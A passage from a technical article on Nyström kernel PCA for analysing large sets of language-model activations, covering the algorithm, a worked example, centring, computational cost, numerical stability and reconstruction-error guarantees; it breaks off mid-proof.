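# Nyström kernel PCA for large sets of neural activations: cost, accuracy and the reach of its reconstruction guarantees

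## Neural activation sets, kernel PCA and the cost of the full kernel matrix

Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) is a statistical method for finding curved, low-dimensional structure in a collection of vectors. It extends ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds only flat structure. Kernel PCA starts from a table that compares every vector with every other. The size of this table grows with the square of the number of vectors, so the method becomes impractical for large collections. The Nyström method instead compares every vector with a small sample of them. *Kernel PCA with the Nyström Method* (Hallgren, 2021) gives a full derivation of the combined method. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, could use it to analyze the large collections of vectors that language models produce, since a model produces a new vector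 for every word it processes.

### Activation sets

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation. Running the model over a body of text and saving the activations from one place in the model produces an activation set of n vectors of dimension d. The usual place is the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096.

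A context is a document or prompt that the model processes in a single pass. Each context yields one vector per token, so activation sets grow quickly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) recorded activations over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) kept only the last token's activations, which gave them one vector per context at each place they recorded.

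The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the architecture, so reading them one by one is of little use. Researchers instead look for a few directions along which the vectors vary. This practice is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Jeffrey Elman's 1991 use of PCA on the hidden states of a small recurrent network.

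In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions while playing 275 characters, including a bard, a hive and a consultant, and averaged the activations for each character. When they ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors, only 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance. The first component ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, close to the model's default Assistant persona. They then used a closely related direction to detect when a model was drifting out of its usual persona and to keep it in that persona.

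### Linear PCA and its cost

PCA begins by subtracting the mean μ from every activation. It then forms the covariance matrix, a d by d table of how the coordinates vary together:

C = (1/n) Σ (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ_j is the variance along its component. The r components with the largest eigenvalues span an r-dimensional subspace that captures a share (λ_1 + … + λ_r) / (λ_1 + … + λ_d) of the variance. The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the centred points and their projections onto the subspace, and it equals the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, λ_{r+1} + … + λ_d. No other subspace of the same dimension has a smaller error on those points.

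In language models, a few components often account for much of the variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components account for 40–90% of the variance in residual streams of roughly 5,000 dimensions. Some researchers measure how many dimensions a model is using by counting the components needed to reach a threshold, such as 98% of the variance, as in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026).

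These percentages can be misleading, because large vectors dominate any average of squared distances. Many models have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance on the first component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions) explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that component. A PCA subspace can get a near-perfect score for the same reason. *Functional Subspace* avoids part of the problem by first scaling every vector to length one.

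Linear PCA is already practical on millions of activations. The covariance matrix also equals (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ − μμᵀ, so a program can read the activations once, keep two running sums and discard each vector after use. (When the mean is large, the sums need extra numerical precision.) The work is of order nd². For a million vectors with d = 4,096, that is about 1.7 × 10¹³ multiply-adds, which a data-centre GPU can do in seconds. The matrix takes 67 MB in single precision, however many vectors go into it. A method that needs more computation is therefore worth using only if it captures something linear PCA misses.

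### Features on circles and curves

The usual justification is that some of what a model represents appears to lie on circles or curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found days of the week and months of the year arranged in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use such circles for calendar arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve. Although only the count varies along this curve, PCA needed six components to capture 95% of its variance. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and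 Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted loops to weekdays and months and open curves to letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. For ages, the distance between the model's output distributions had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the curve and 0.36 with straight-line distance.

Researchers disagree about how continuous these curves are. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the weekday circle in the same Llama model. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also used about 33,000 excerpts of web text and removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike. This left seven clusters, with the arcs between them largely empty. On their account, the smooth behaviour that Wurgaft and colleagues saw depends on intervening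 close to the output. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous ones such as colour. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curved structure for colour and temperature, though they call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope.

Linear PCA can find a low-dimensional linear subspace that contains a curve, but it cannot provide a coordinate that follows the curve's bends. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles lie in such subspaces, and six linear components capture nearly all of the counting curve.

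### Kernels and kernel PCA

A kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product, k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, where φ is a map that sends the activations into a feature space. A pattern that is curved among the activations may be flat in the feature space, in which case PCA there will detect it.

The feature map of the polynomial kernel k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)² consists of a constant, every coordinate and every product of two coordinates, with suitable weights. For d = 4,096, this gives about 8.4 million features, and their covariance matrix would have 7 × 10¹³ entries. Evaluating the kernel gives the inner product of two such feature vectors with little more computation than the dot product x·y.

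The Gaussian kernel goes further:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions. The similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 once they are far apart relative to the bandwidth σ. Since k(x, x) = 1 for every x, all the images φ(x) have length one, and a massive activation cannot dominate the average through its size alone. The results depend strongly on the bandwidth, however. If σ is very small, each activation resembles only itself and there is no low-dimensional structure to find, while a very large σ gives a result close to linear PCA.

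PCA in the feature space never has to write out φ(x). Any direction at right angles to all the images carries no variance, so each principal component must be a weighted sum of the n images, and only the weights are unknown. They come out of the kernel matrix K, the n by n table of k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of points, in three steps:

1. Compute K.
2. Centre it, which amounts to subtracting the mean image from every image: K′ = K − 1ₙK − K1ₙ + 1ₙK1ₙ, where 1ₙ is the n by n matrix whose entries all equal 1/n.
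3. Find the eigenvectors u_j and eigenvalues ℓ_j of K′. The j-th component is the sum of the centred images with weights u_j / √ℓ_j, and it captures variance ℓ_j / n.

With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y, this procedure reproduces linear PCA. The centring step matters with a Gaussian kernel because, as Hallgren notes, the data's images in feature space can never average to zero when the kernel is positive everywhere.

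Kernel PCA does not always describe data with fewer components than linear PCA. For points spaced evenly around a circle, the first two components of Gaussian kernel PCA are the cosine and sine of the angle, the same two that linear PCA returns. The later components are cosines and sines of multiples of the angle, which no linear function of the activation can provide. These help separate positions along the curve but do not help detect the circle itself.

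Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, have already applied kernel PCA to activations, using polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3. They used it for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, and their method generally beat a linear one on two small models. They preferred kernel PCA to the visualisation methods t-SNE and UMAP because it yields a function that applies to new activations, while those methods would have to rerun their optimisation. Their direct evidence of curvature is weaker. They compared distances under a learned metric with straight-line distances in a compressed space and treated ratios other than 1 as a sign of curvature, but a flat space stretched by the compression would also give such ratios.

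### The cost of the full kernel matrix

The covariance matrix has a fixed size, but the kernel matrix K has n² entries for n activations. For one million activations, K has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 TB at four bytes each, while the activations themselves take up only 16 GB. K is symmetric, so a program can store just half of it, but 2 TB is still far more than the memory of any single GPU. The eigendecomposition takes on the order of n³ floating-point operations, which Hallgren puts at about 9n³.

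| Activations n | Linear PCA: multiply-adds for C (d = 4,096) | Kernel PCA: memory for K | Kernel PCA: operations for all eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 0.4 GB | 9 × 10¹² |
| 100,000 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 40 GB | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4 TB | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 million | 8.4 × 10¹³ | 100 TB | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

Exact kernel PCA on ten thousand vectors runs on a laptop, so there is no reason to approximate it. For a million vectors, the eigendecomposition would take about 25 hours on a machine that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, if the machine could hold the matrix. For the 5 million vectors in Delisle and Tan, it would take about 130 days.

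Iterative solvers can avoid the cubic term when only the leading components are needed. They repeatedly multiply K by a vector, using n² multiply-adds each time. Each multiplication must either read all 4 TB of K or recompute every entry from the activations, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per pass. The work therefore still grows quadratically with n. Projecting a new activation onto the components also requires a kernel evaluation against each of the n original activations, so the user must keep all of them.

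### Two reconstruction errors

An approximation to kernel PCA will lose some accuracy, and there are two ways to measure how much. Write P_V for projection onto a subspace V of the feature space, and let φ(x) now stand for the centred image. The empirical reconstruction error is an average over the points in hand:

R_n(V) = (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − P_V φ(x_i)‖²

The population reconstruction error, which Hallgren calls the true error, is the same quantity averaged over the distribution from which the points came:

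R(V) = E ‖φ(X) − P_V φ(X)‖²

Suppose a distribution gives probability 1/4 to each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and we sample only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With the plain kernel, one component along the horizontal axis has empirical error 0 and population error 1/2.

The standard way to relate the empirical error to the population error is to assume that the points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each point is drawn from the same distribution and that, once the distribution is known, the other points don't help predict that point. A theorem about only the observed points doesn't need this assumption. If the subspace is fixed in advance, i.i.d. points make the empirical error an unbiased estimate of the population error. But kernel PCA fits its subspace to the observed points, so its empirical error is too low on average, and a theorem about new activations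 has to bound the difference.

The assumption that activations are identically distributed is also restrictive. The components that Lu and colleagues found among role-playing characters accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses.

Replacing K with comparisons to a small sample raises the questions of whether the approximation is practical for millions of activations and what error guarantees hold, both for the activations in hand and for new ones.

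## How Nyström kernel PCA works and what it costs

Nyström kernel PCA builds each component as a weighted sum of the images of m sampled activations, called landmarks, instead of all n. It still uses all n activations to choose the weights. The eigenvalue problem shrinks from n by n to m by m, which is easy to solve for m in the thousands.

### The algorithm

Sterge, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2019), in *Gain with no Pain*, derived the leading component, and Hallgren derived the full set along with the scores, which are the coordinates of each activation along the components. Without centring, the steps are:

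1. Choose m landmarks z_1, …, z_m from the n activations. Uniform random sampling is the simplest rule, though leverage scores or random pivoting can do better.
2. Compute K_mm, the m by m table of similarities between landmarks, and K_nm, the n by m table of similarities between activations and landmarks. K_mn is K_nm transposed.
3. Form the m by m matrix M = K_mm^{-1/2} K_mn K_nm K_mm^{-1/2}.
4. Find the r eigenvectors u_1, …, u_r of M with the largest eigenvalues. The j-th component is the sum of the landmark images with weights K_mm^{-1/2} u_j. It captures variance equal to the j-th eigenvalue divided by n.
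5. For any activation x, old or new, list its similarities to the m landmarks in a vector k_m(x). The score of x on component j is u_jᵀ K_mm^{-1/2} k_m(x).

M comes from finding the unit-length direction in the span of the landmark images that maximises the average squared inner product with the n images. A direction v = Σ α_j φ(z_j) in this span has squared length αᵀK_mm α. Its inner products with the n images are the entries of K_nm α, so the average squared inner product is αᵀK_mn K_nm α / n. Substituting u = K_mm^{1/2} α turns the length constraint into ‖u‖ = 1 and the average into uᵀMu / n, which the top eigenvector of M maximises. Each later eigenvector does the same among directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

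An equivalent description is easier to program. Define

ψ(x) = K_mm^{-1/2} k_m(x)

The m entries of ψ(x) are the coordinates of φ(x) after projection onto the landmark span. M is the sum of ψ(x_i)ψ(x_i)ᵀ over all the activations, so Nyström kernel PCA is ordinary PCA on the vectors ψ(x_i). The inner products ψ(x_i)·ψ(x_j) are the entries of K_nm K_mm^{-1} K_mn, the Nyström approximation to K.

The same description explains why the result is the best subspace available within the landmark span. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from φ(x) to any subspace V of the span splits into two parts:

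‖φ(x) − P_V φ(x)‖² = ‖φ(x) − P_m φ(x)‖² + ‖P_m φ(x) − P_V φ(x)‖²

Here P_m is the projection onto the span of all the landmarks. The first part depends only on the landmarks. The second is the reconstruction error of PCA on the ψ vectors, and PCA minimizes its average over all r-dimensional subspaces. Any remaining gap between Nyström and exact kernel PCA therefore comes from the choice of landmarks.

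### A worked example

Consider an example with four activations in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 2), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)². The feature map sends (p, q) to (p², √2pq, q²), so the feature space has three dimensions. The first two activations are the landmarks. Their kernel values with themselves are 1 and 16, and their kernel value with each other is 0, so K_mm = diag(1, 16) and K_mm^{-1/2} = diag(1, 1/4).

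| Activation | k(x, x) | Similarity to each landmark | ψ(x) | Score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), landmark | 1 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 0.92 |
| (0, 2), landmark | 16 | 0, 16 | (0, 4) | 1.59 |
| (2, 1) | 25 | 4, 4 | (4, 1) | 4.07 |
| (2, −1) | 25 | 4, 4 | (4, 1) | 4.07 |

Summing the products of the ψ coordinates gives M, whose rows are (33, 8) and (8, 18). Its eigenvalues are 36.47 and 14.53, and its top eigenvector is u_1 = (0.918, 0.398). The first component captures 36.47 / 4 = 9.12 of the average squared length, which is (1 + 16 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 16.75. The reconstruction error with one component is therefore 16.75 − 9.12 = 7.63.

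A new activation (1, 1) has similarities 1 and 4 to the landmarks, so ψ = (1, 1) and its score is 0.918 + 0.398 = 1.32. The activation's squared distance from the component is k(x, x) minus the squared score, or 4 − 1.73 = 2.27.

The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) get identical scores because they differ only in the middle feature, √2pq, which is zero for both landmarks. Exact kernel PCA on these four points has eigenvalues 36.47, 16 and 14.53, and its second component is the middle feature. The Nyström version finds the first component exactly but cannot find the second, however many activations go into M, because the second lies outside the span of the landmarks.

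### Nyström kernel PCA and PCA on the landmarks alone

A method that Hallgren calls Subset PCA takes less computation because it chooses directions by running kernel PCA on the landmarks alone. In the example, the second landmark has the longer image, so Subset PCA picks its direction first. That direction captures only 18 / 4 = 4.5 of the average squared length, because the other two activations point mostly in the direction of the first landmark.

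| Components kept | Error, Subset PCA | Error, Nyström | Error, exact kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.25 | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.63 |

Hallgren proved that this pattern is general. For any number of components r, the first r Nyström components capture at least as much of the full dataset's variance as the first r Subset PCA components. They capture strictly more when r < m and the data come from a continuous distribution, and the same amount when r = m. The Nyström variances therefore majorize the Subset PCA variances.

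This is because both methods choose perpendicular directions within the same m-dimensional span. The Nyström variances are the eigenvalues of M / n, while the Subset PCA variances are the diagonal entries of the same matrix written in a different basis. The sum of the largest r eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix is at least the sum of any r of its diagonal entries, and the full sets of eigenvalues and diagonal entries both sum to the trace. When r = m, both methods return the entire landmark span, so their errors are also equal on new activations.

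The pass over the full dataset is therefore useful only for ranking directions. Researchers who keep all 4,096 components from 4,096 landmarks can skip it, since the landmarks already determine the subspace. The pass matters when r is much smaller than m, as it usually is when they want a few directions to inspect.

The original Nyström method for kernel matrices, from 2001, takes the eigenvectors of K_mm, extends them to all n points and multiplies the eigenvalues by n/m. Hallgren points out that the extended eigenvectors are not perpendicular and that the rescaled eigenvalues are not the variances along any components. In the example, this method estimates the top two eigenvalues as 32 and 2, while the true values are 36.47 and 16.

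### Centring in feature space

*Gain with no Pain* assumes that the images average to zero, which they cannot do under a Gaussian kernel. The correction is to subtract the mean of the n vectors ψ(x_i) from each of them before forming M. In the worked example, the mean is (2.25, 1.5), and the centred matrix has rows (12.75, −5.5) and (−5.5, 9). Its top eigenvector is (0.813, −0.582), about 59 degrees away from the uncentred one, which pointed roughly towards the mean of the data. The centred component contrasts the two landmark directions.

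Published versions do this in two ways. Sterge and Sriperumbudur (2021), in *Statistical Optimality and Computational Efficiency of Nyström Kernel PCA*, subtract the mean from each column of K_nm, which amounts to inserting a centring matrix into M:

M_c = K_mm^{-1/2} K_mn (I − 1ₙ) K_nm K_mm^{-1/2}

They divide by n − 1 instead of n to get an unbiased variance estimate, which doesn't affect the directions. Hallgren also recentres the landmarks by projecting the mean image of all n activations onto the landmark span and subtracting the result from every landmark image. He then recomputes K_nm and K_mm from the shifted images.

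The algebra does not support Hallgren's criticism that the other version neither maximises the variance nor minimises the reconstruction error, and that it fails to reproduce exact kernel PCA when m = n. For a direction v = Σ α_j φ(z_j), the variance of the centred data along v is αᵀK_mn (I − 1ₙ) K_nm α / n, and maximising it over v of unit length gives the eigenvectors of M_c. When m = n, M_c becomes K^{1/2} (I − 1ₙ) K^{1/2}, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the centred kernel matrix K′ and leads to the same components.

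The two versions agree in nearly all cases. Hallgren's shifted landmark images span the same space as the originals unless the weights that express the projected mean as a combination of landmark images sum to exactly 1. In the worked example, both versions give eigenvalues of 16.69 and 5.06. When m = n, the weights sum to 1 and Hallgren's centred K_mm is singular, so his formula needs a pseudo-inverse.

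Sterge and Sriperumbudur's derivation does contain a mistake, however. They state the problem as a search over weighted sums whose weights add up to zero, but drop that restriction when they solve it. In the example, the weights of the top component add up to 0.67. Imposing the restriction would have lowered the top eigenvalue from 16.69 to 11.81, so Hallgren's complaint about variance would apply to the problem as they state it, though not to the formula they give. The journal version (Sterge and Sriperumbudur, 2022) keeps both the formula and the restricted search space.

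Centring also affects how a user measures the error. The empirical reconstruction error around the true mean image requires the length of that mean, which is an average over all n² entries of K. Hallgren suggests an approximation that uses only K_nm. Measuring distances from the projected mean instead gives a quantity that is cheap to compute exactly:

average of k(x_i, x_i) − ‖ψ̄‖² − (λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_r)

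Here ψ̄ is the mean of the ψ(x_i) and the λ̃_j are the captured variances. For a Gaussian kernel, the first term is 1. This error is never smaller than the error around the true mean, so it is a conservative figure to report.

### Cost

Sterge and colleagues give a running time of order nm² + m³ and memory of order m². The running time excludes the kernel evaluations, which are a large part of the computation when activations have thousands of coordinates. Each evaluation requires a dot product of length d, so computing K_nm takes about nmd multiply-adds.

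To achieve the memory figure, the program must avoid storing all of K_nm, which has nm entries. It reads the activations in batches, computes the rows of K_nm for one batch, adds their contribution to K_mn K_nm and to the column sums (for centring), and discards the rows. Between batches it keeps only the m by m matrices, the column sums and the landmarks.

Take 10 million activations with d = m = 4,096:

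- The kernel columns take nmd ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, plus 4 × 10¹⁰ exponentials for a Gaussian kernel.
- Accumulating K_mn K_nm takes nm² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ more.
- The eigendecompositions of K_mm and M take about 10¹² operations together, which is less than 1% of the total.
- Each m by m matrix takes 67 MB in single precision, and so do the landmarks. Storing all of K_nm would have taken 164 GB, and the full kernel matrix K would take 400 TB.

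Linear PCA on the same data takes nd² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, and the Nyström version takes about twice as many. A machine that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the Nyström arithmetic in about 7 seconds, and reading 164 GB of activations from disk would probably take longer. The eigendecomposition in exact kernel PCA would take the same machine almost three years.

The cost relative to linear PCA is m/d + (m/d)², so it rises quickly once there are more landmarks than coordinates.

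| Landmarks m | Kernel columns | Accumulating K_mn K_nm | Memory per m by m matrix | Cost relative to linear PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 4 MB | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 67 MB | 2 |
| 16,384 | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 GB | 20 |
| 65,536 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 17 GB | 272 |

Sterge and Sriperumbudur compare the method with a fairer baseline, an iterative solver that takes time of order n²r. By this comparison, the Nyström version is faster only when m is below about √(nr), or roughly 32,000 for n = 10⁷ and r = 100. But the comparison doesn't include kernel evaluations. The solver needs all n² of them, which takes 4 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds at d = 4,096, about nine times the total for the Nyström version with 65,536 landmarks.

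Scoring a new activation takes m kernel evaluations, or 1.7 × 10⁷ multiply-adds at m = 4,096. Exact kernel PCA would need 4 × 10¹⁰, and linear PCA needs dr, which is 4 × 10⁵ for 100 components. A monitor that scores every token as a model runs would therefore need about 40 times as much computation with Nyström kernel PCA as with linear PCA.

### The linear kernel gains nothing

With the kernel k(x, y) = x·y, the feature space is the original d-dimensional activation space. Any d landmarks in general position span all of it, so projection onto their span changes nothing. Writing Z for the m by d matrix of landmarks, the approximate similarity between x and y is

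xᵀZᵀ (ZZᵀ)⁺ Z y = xᵀy

whenever Z has rank d. (The ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is necessary when m > d because ZZᵀ still has rank d.) The Nyström approximation is then exact, and the method returns the ordinary principal components at twice the price or more. With fewer than d landmarks, it can be cheaper than linear PCA, but it loses all the variance outside the landmark span.

A perfect reconstruction of K from 4,096 landmarks is therefore unsurprising if the kernel is linear and d = 4,096. A Gaussian kernel with a very wide bandwidth behaves almost like a linear one, so a good approximation there may also be weak evidence about curved structure.

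An exact approximation needs many more landmarks when the kernel is non-linear. The three-dimensional feature space in the worked example would need three, and the quadratic kernel (x·y + 1)² at d = 4,096 would need about 8.4 million. With a Gaussian kernel, the images of distinct activations are always linearly independent, so the approximation is exact only if every distinct activation is a landmark. In all these cases, the method depends on the images lying close to the landmark span, though not in it.

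### Random Fourier features

The main alternative also replaces each activation with a short vector and runs ordinary PCA on the result, but it doesn't use landmarks. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the definition. For M_r features, draw random vectors ω_1, …, ω_{M_r} and random angles b_1, …, b_{M_r}, and set

φ_rff(x) = √(2/M_r) · (cos(ω_1·x + b_1), …, cos(ω_{M_r}·x + b_{M_r}))

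The angles are uniform between 0 and 2π. The distribution of the ω_i is the Fourier transform of the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, each coordinate of ω_i is an independent normal variable with standard deviation 1/σ. The inner product φ_rff(x)·φ_rff(y) equals k(x, y) on average, with a typical error of order 1/√M_r, or around 0.016 for 4,096 features.

Random features take about as much computation as an equal number of landmarks, and there is no K_mm to invert. But the method works only for kernels that depend on the difference x − y, which rules out the polynomial kernels that Raval and colleagues used for steering. The random vectors also do not depend on where the activations lie. If the activations occupy a small part of the space, landmarks drawn from them will be in that part too, while random features approximate the kernel everywhere.

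Nyström also lets a user compute the approximation error for each activation. Projection cannot lengthen a vector, so ‖ψ(x)‖² never exceeds k(x, x), and the difference is exactly the squared distance from φ(x) to the landmark span. With random features, the squared length of φ_rff(x) can be larger or smaller than k(x, x). The random-feature components also belong to a different feature space, so their reconstruction error in the original feature space is not defined, and Sterge and Sriperumbudur had to use a weaker measure of error to compare the two methods. *Approximate Kernel PCA* (2022) analyses the random-feature version and finds that it can also save computation without losing statistical accuracy.

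Fang and colleagues applied both methods to features from image classifiers, where ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images made using the full kernel matrix nearly prohibitive. They aimed to detect inputs unlike the training data. Such inputs should have large reconstruction errors.

### Near-duplicate landmarks and rounding error

Computing K_mm^{-1/2} is the step most likely to go wrong in practice. Suppose two landmarks are 0.001σ apart under a Gaussian kernel. Their similarity is 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷, so K_mm has an eigenvalue no larger than 5 × 10⁻⁷, and K_mm^{-1/2} multiplies anything along that eigenvector by at least 1,400. Rounding errors in single precision start at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per entry and grow with the length of the dot products. They can exceed such a small eigenvalue or make it negative, and a negative eigenvalue has no real square root.

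Activation sets also contain exact duplicates. Many language models start every context with the same marker token, which has the same activation vector every time because later tokens cannot affect it. If contexts are 1,000 tokens long, a uniform sample of 4,096 landmarks will include about four copies of this vector. Removing duplicates before sampling solves this part of the problem.

The rest of the problem is harder to avoid. Bucci, Nakatsukasa and Park (2025), in *Numerical Stability of the Nyström Method*, point out that K_mm is almost always ill-conditioned when K is close to low rank, which is when the Nyström method should work well. They illustrate this with a 3 by 3 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1, γ² and 0, where γ is about the size of a rounding error. Using the first two columns as landmarks should reproduce the matrix perfectly. A standard implementation computes the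 Cholesky factorisation K_mm = RᵀR, and the second diagonal entry of R should be γ. If rounding changes it to δγ with δ small, the approximation error is γ²(1/δ² − 1), which grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

The usual remedy is to discard the directions in which K_mm is too small to be reliable. Bucci and colleagues stop the Cholesky factorisation once the largest remaining diagonal entry falls below about ten times the product of the rounding unit and the largest eigenvalue of K. Hallgren discards eigenvalues below 10⁻¹², which makes sense only in double precision. Another option is adding a small constant to the diagonal of K_mm. Bucci and colleagues say that this seems stable in practice, though the existing analysis does not rule out large growth in rounding errors.

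They also prove that, with well-chosen landmarks, the rounding error of their truncated version does not depend on how ill-conditioned K is. They conclude that single precision is safe when moderate accuracy is enough, but this doesn't carry over easily to 10 million activations. Their bound multiplies the truncation threshold by n√(nm), which is about 2 × 10¹² for m = 4,096. They describe such factors as worst-case artefacts, but a bound this loose gives no assurance in single precision. The threshold itself can also be too high. If the largest eigenvalue of K is 10⁶, a tenth of its maximum under a Gaussian kernel, the threshold in single precision is about 0.6, and truncation would discard many directions that the landmarks represent well. Double precision lowers the threshold to about 10⁻⁹.

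Accumulating K_mn K_nm and then multiplying by K_mm^{-1/2} on both sides amplifies the accumulated rounding error twice. Bucci and colleagues instead apply the inverse factor directly to K_nm. A program can do the same in batches by computing ψ(x) for each activation before summing the products. In the example above, this requires up to another 1.7 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, which brings the total computation to about three times that of linear PCA.

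Truncation cannot fully make up for badly placed landmarks. *Fast deterministic approximation of symmetric indefinite kernel matrices with high dimensional datasets* (2021) tested the centres of k-means clusters as landmarks. The approximation became unstable as the number of landmarks rose from about 220 to 440, because many of the centres crowded into dense regions. Truncation restored stability but sometimes added more error than the Nyström approximation itself, and landmarks spread more evenly over the data worked better. The tests used indefinite kernels, which are not inner products in any feature space and are harder to handle than a Gaussian kernel. Crowding is still a concern for activations, since a uniform sample puts most of its landmarks where the data are densest.

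## Guarantees for a fixed set of activations

The theorems in this section treat the activations as fixed. The only randomness is in the choice of landmarks, which the user controls, so the theorems hold however the activations arose and however strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other. But they cover only the activations in the set, not new ones. They also require the user to sample landmarks at random from the whole set, so they don't apply if the landmarks are just the first 4,096 activations in a file, which may all come from a few contexts.

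### Computing the empirical error exactly

The empirical error itself needs no theorem. Write K̃ for the Nyström approximation K_nm K_mm^{-1} K_mn. The diagonal entries of K − K̃ are the differences k(x_i, x_i) − ‖ψ(x_i)‖², which are the squared distances from the images to the landmark span. Averaging them gives

tr(K − K̃)/n = (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − P_m φ(x_i)‖²

Without centring, the error of the final subspace V is the average squared length minus the captured variances, as in the worked example:

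R_n(V) = tr(K)/n − (λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_r)

A program that runs Nyström kernel PCA already has every term on the right-hand side. For a Gaussian kernel, tr(K)/n = 1, so if the top 100 captured variances sum to 0.83, the empirical error is 0.17, up to rounding.

What the user doesn't know is how much better exact kernel PCA would have done. Write ℓ_1 ≥ ℓ_2 ≥ … for the eigenvalues of K. The gap between the two errors is

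gap = (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_r)/n − (λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_r)

K − K̃ has no negative eigenvalues, so the gap is never negative. The r largest eigenvalues of K also sum to no more than those of K̃ plus those of K − K̃, which gives

gap ≤ min( r‖K − K̃‖, tr(K − K̃) ) / n

Here ‖K − K̃‖ is the spectral error, the largest eigenvalue of K − K̃. The trace takes little computation and gives an upper bound on the gap. If the average squared distance to the landmark span is 0.02 in the example above, exact kernel PCA would have had an error between 0.15 and 0.17. The bound can be loose. In the four-point example from the previous section, it is 4, while the actual gap with two components is 0.37.

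Both limits on the gap also hold after centring. Centring multiplies K and K̃ by I − 1ₙ on each side, which cannot increase the trace or the largest eigenvalue of their difference.

Theorems are useful for predicting how many landmarks will make the gap small and for bounding the spectral error, which takes a lot of computation to measure because it requires repeated multiplication by K. Musco and Musco (2016) measured this error on random subsets of 20,000 points when they tested their landmark-selection method in *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method*.

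### Leverage scores and effective dimension

A good set of landmarks covers every direction in feature space that matters, including directions that only a few activations share. The ridge leverage score measures how much an activation contributes to this coverage. For a threshold λ > 0, the score of x_i is

s_i = (K(K + λI)^{-1})_ii = min over y of { (1/λ) ‖φ(x_i) − Σ y_j φ(x_j)‖² + ‖y‖² }

The weights y combine all n images, including φ(x_i) itself, to approximate φ(x_i). Putting a weight of 1 on the activation itself gives a perfect reconstruction with a penalty of 1, so no score exceeds 1. If 1,000 activations are identical, a weight of 1/1,000 on each also gives a perfect reconstruction, but with a penalty of only 1/1,000. An isolated activation under a Gaussian kernel scores 1/(1 + λ), so even a unique activation scores low when the threshold λ is large.

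The scores sum to the effective dimension:

d_eff = tr(K(K + λI)^{-1}) = Σ ℓ_j / (ℓ_j + λ)

An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing.

Suppose a program chooses each activation as a landmark independently with probability min(1, 16 s_i log(d_eff/δ)). Musco and Musco prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the spectral error is at most λ and the number of landmarks is of order d_eff log(d_eff/δ). That number is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest rank any approximation with error λ could have. *Faster Low-Rank Approximation and Kernel Ridge Regression via the Block-Nyström Method* (2025) credits Alaoui and Mahoney with showing earlier, in 2015, that this sampling scheme gives strong guarantees in terms of the effective dimension.

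The core of the proof is short. Give each landmark z a weight of 1/p, where p is its probability of selection. With high probability, every unit direction w in feature space then satisfies

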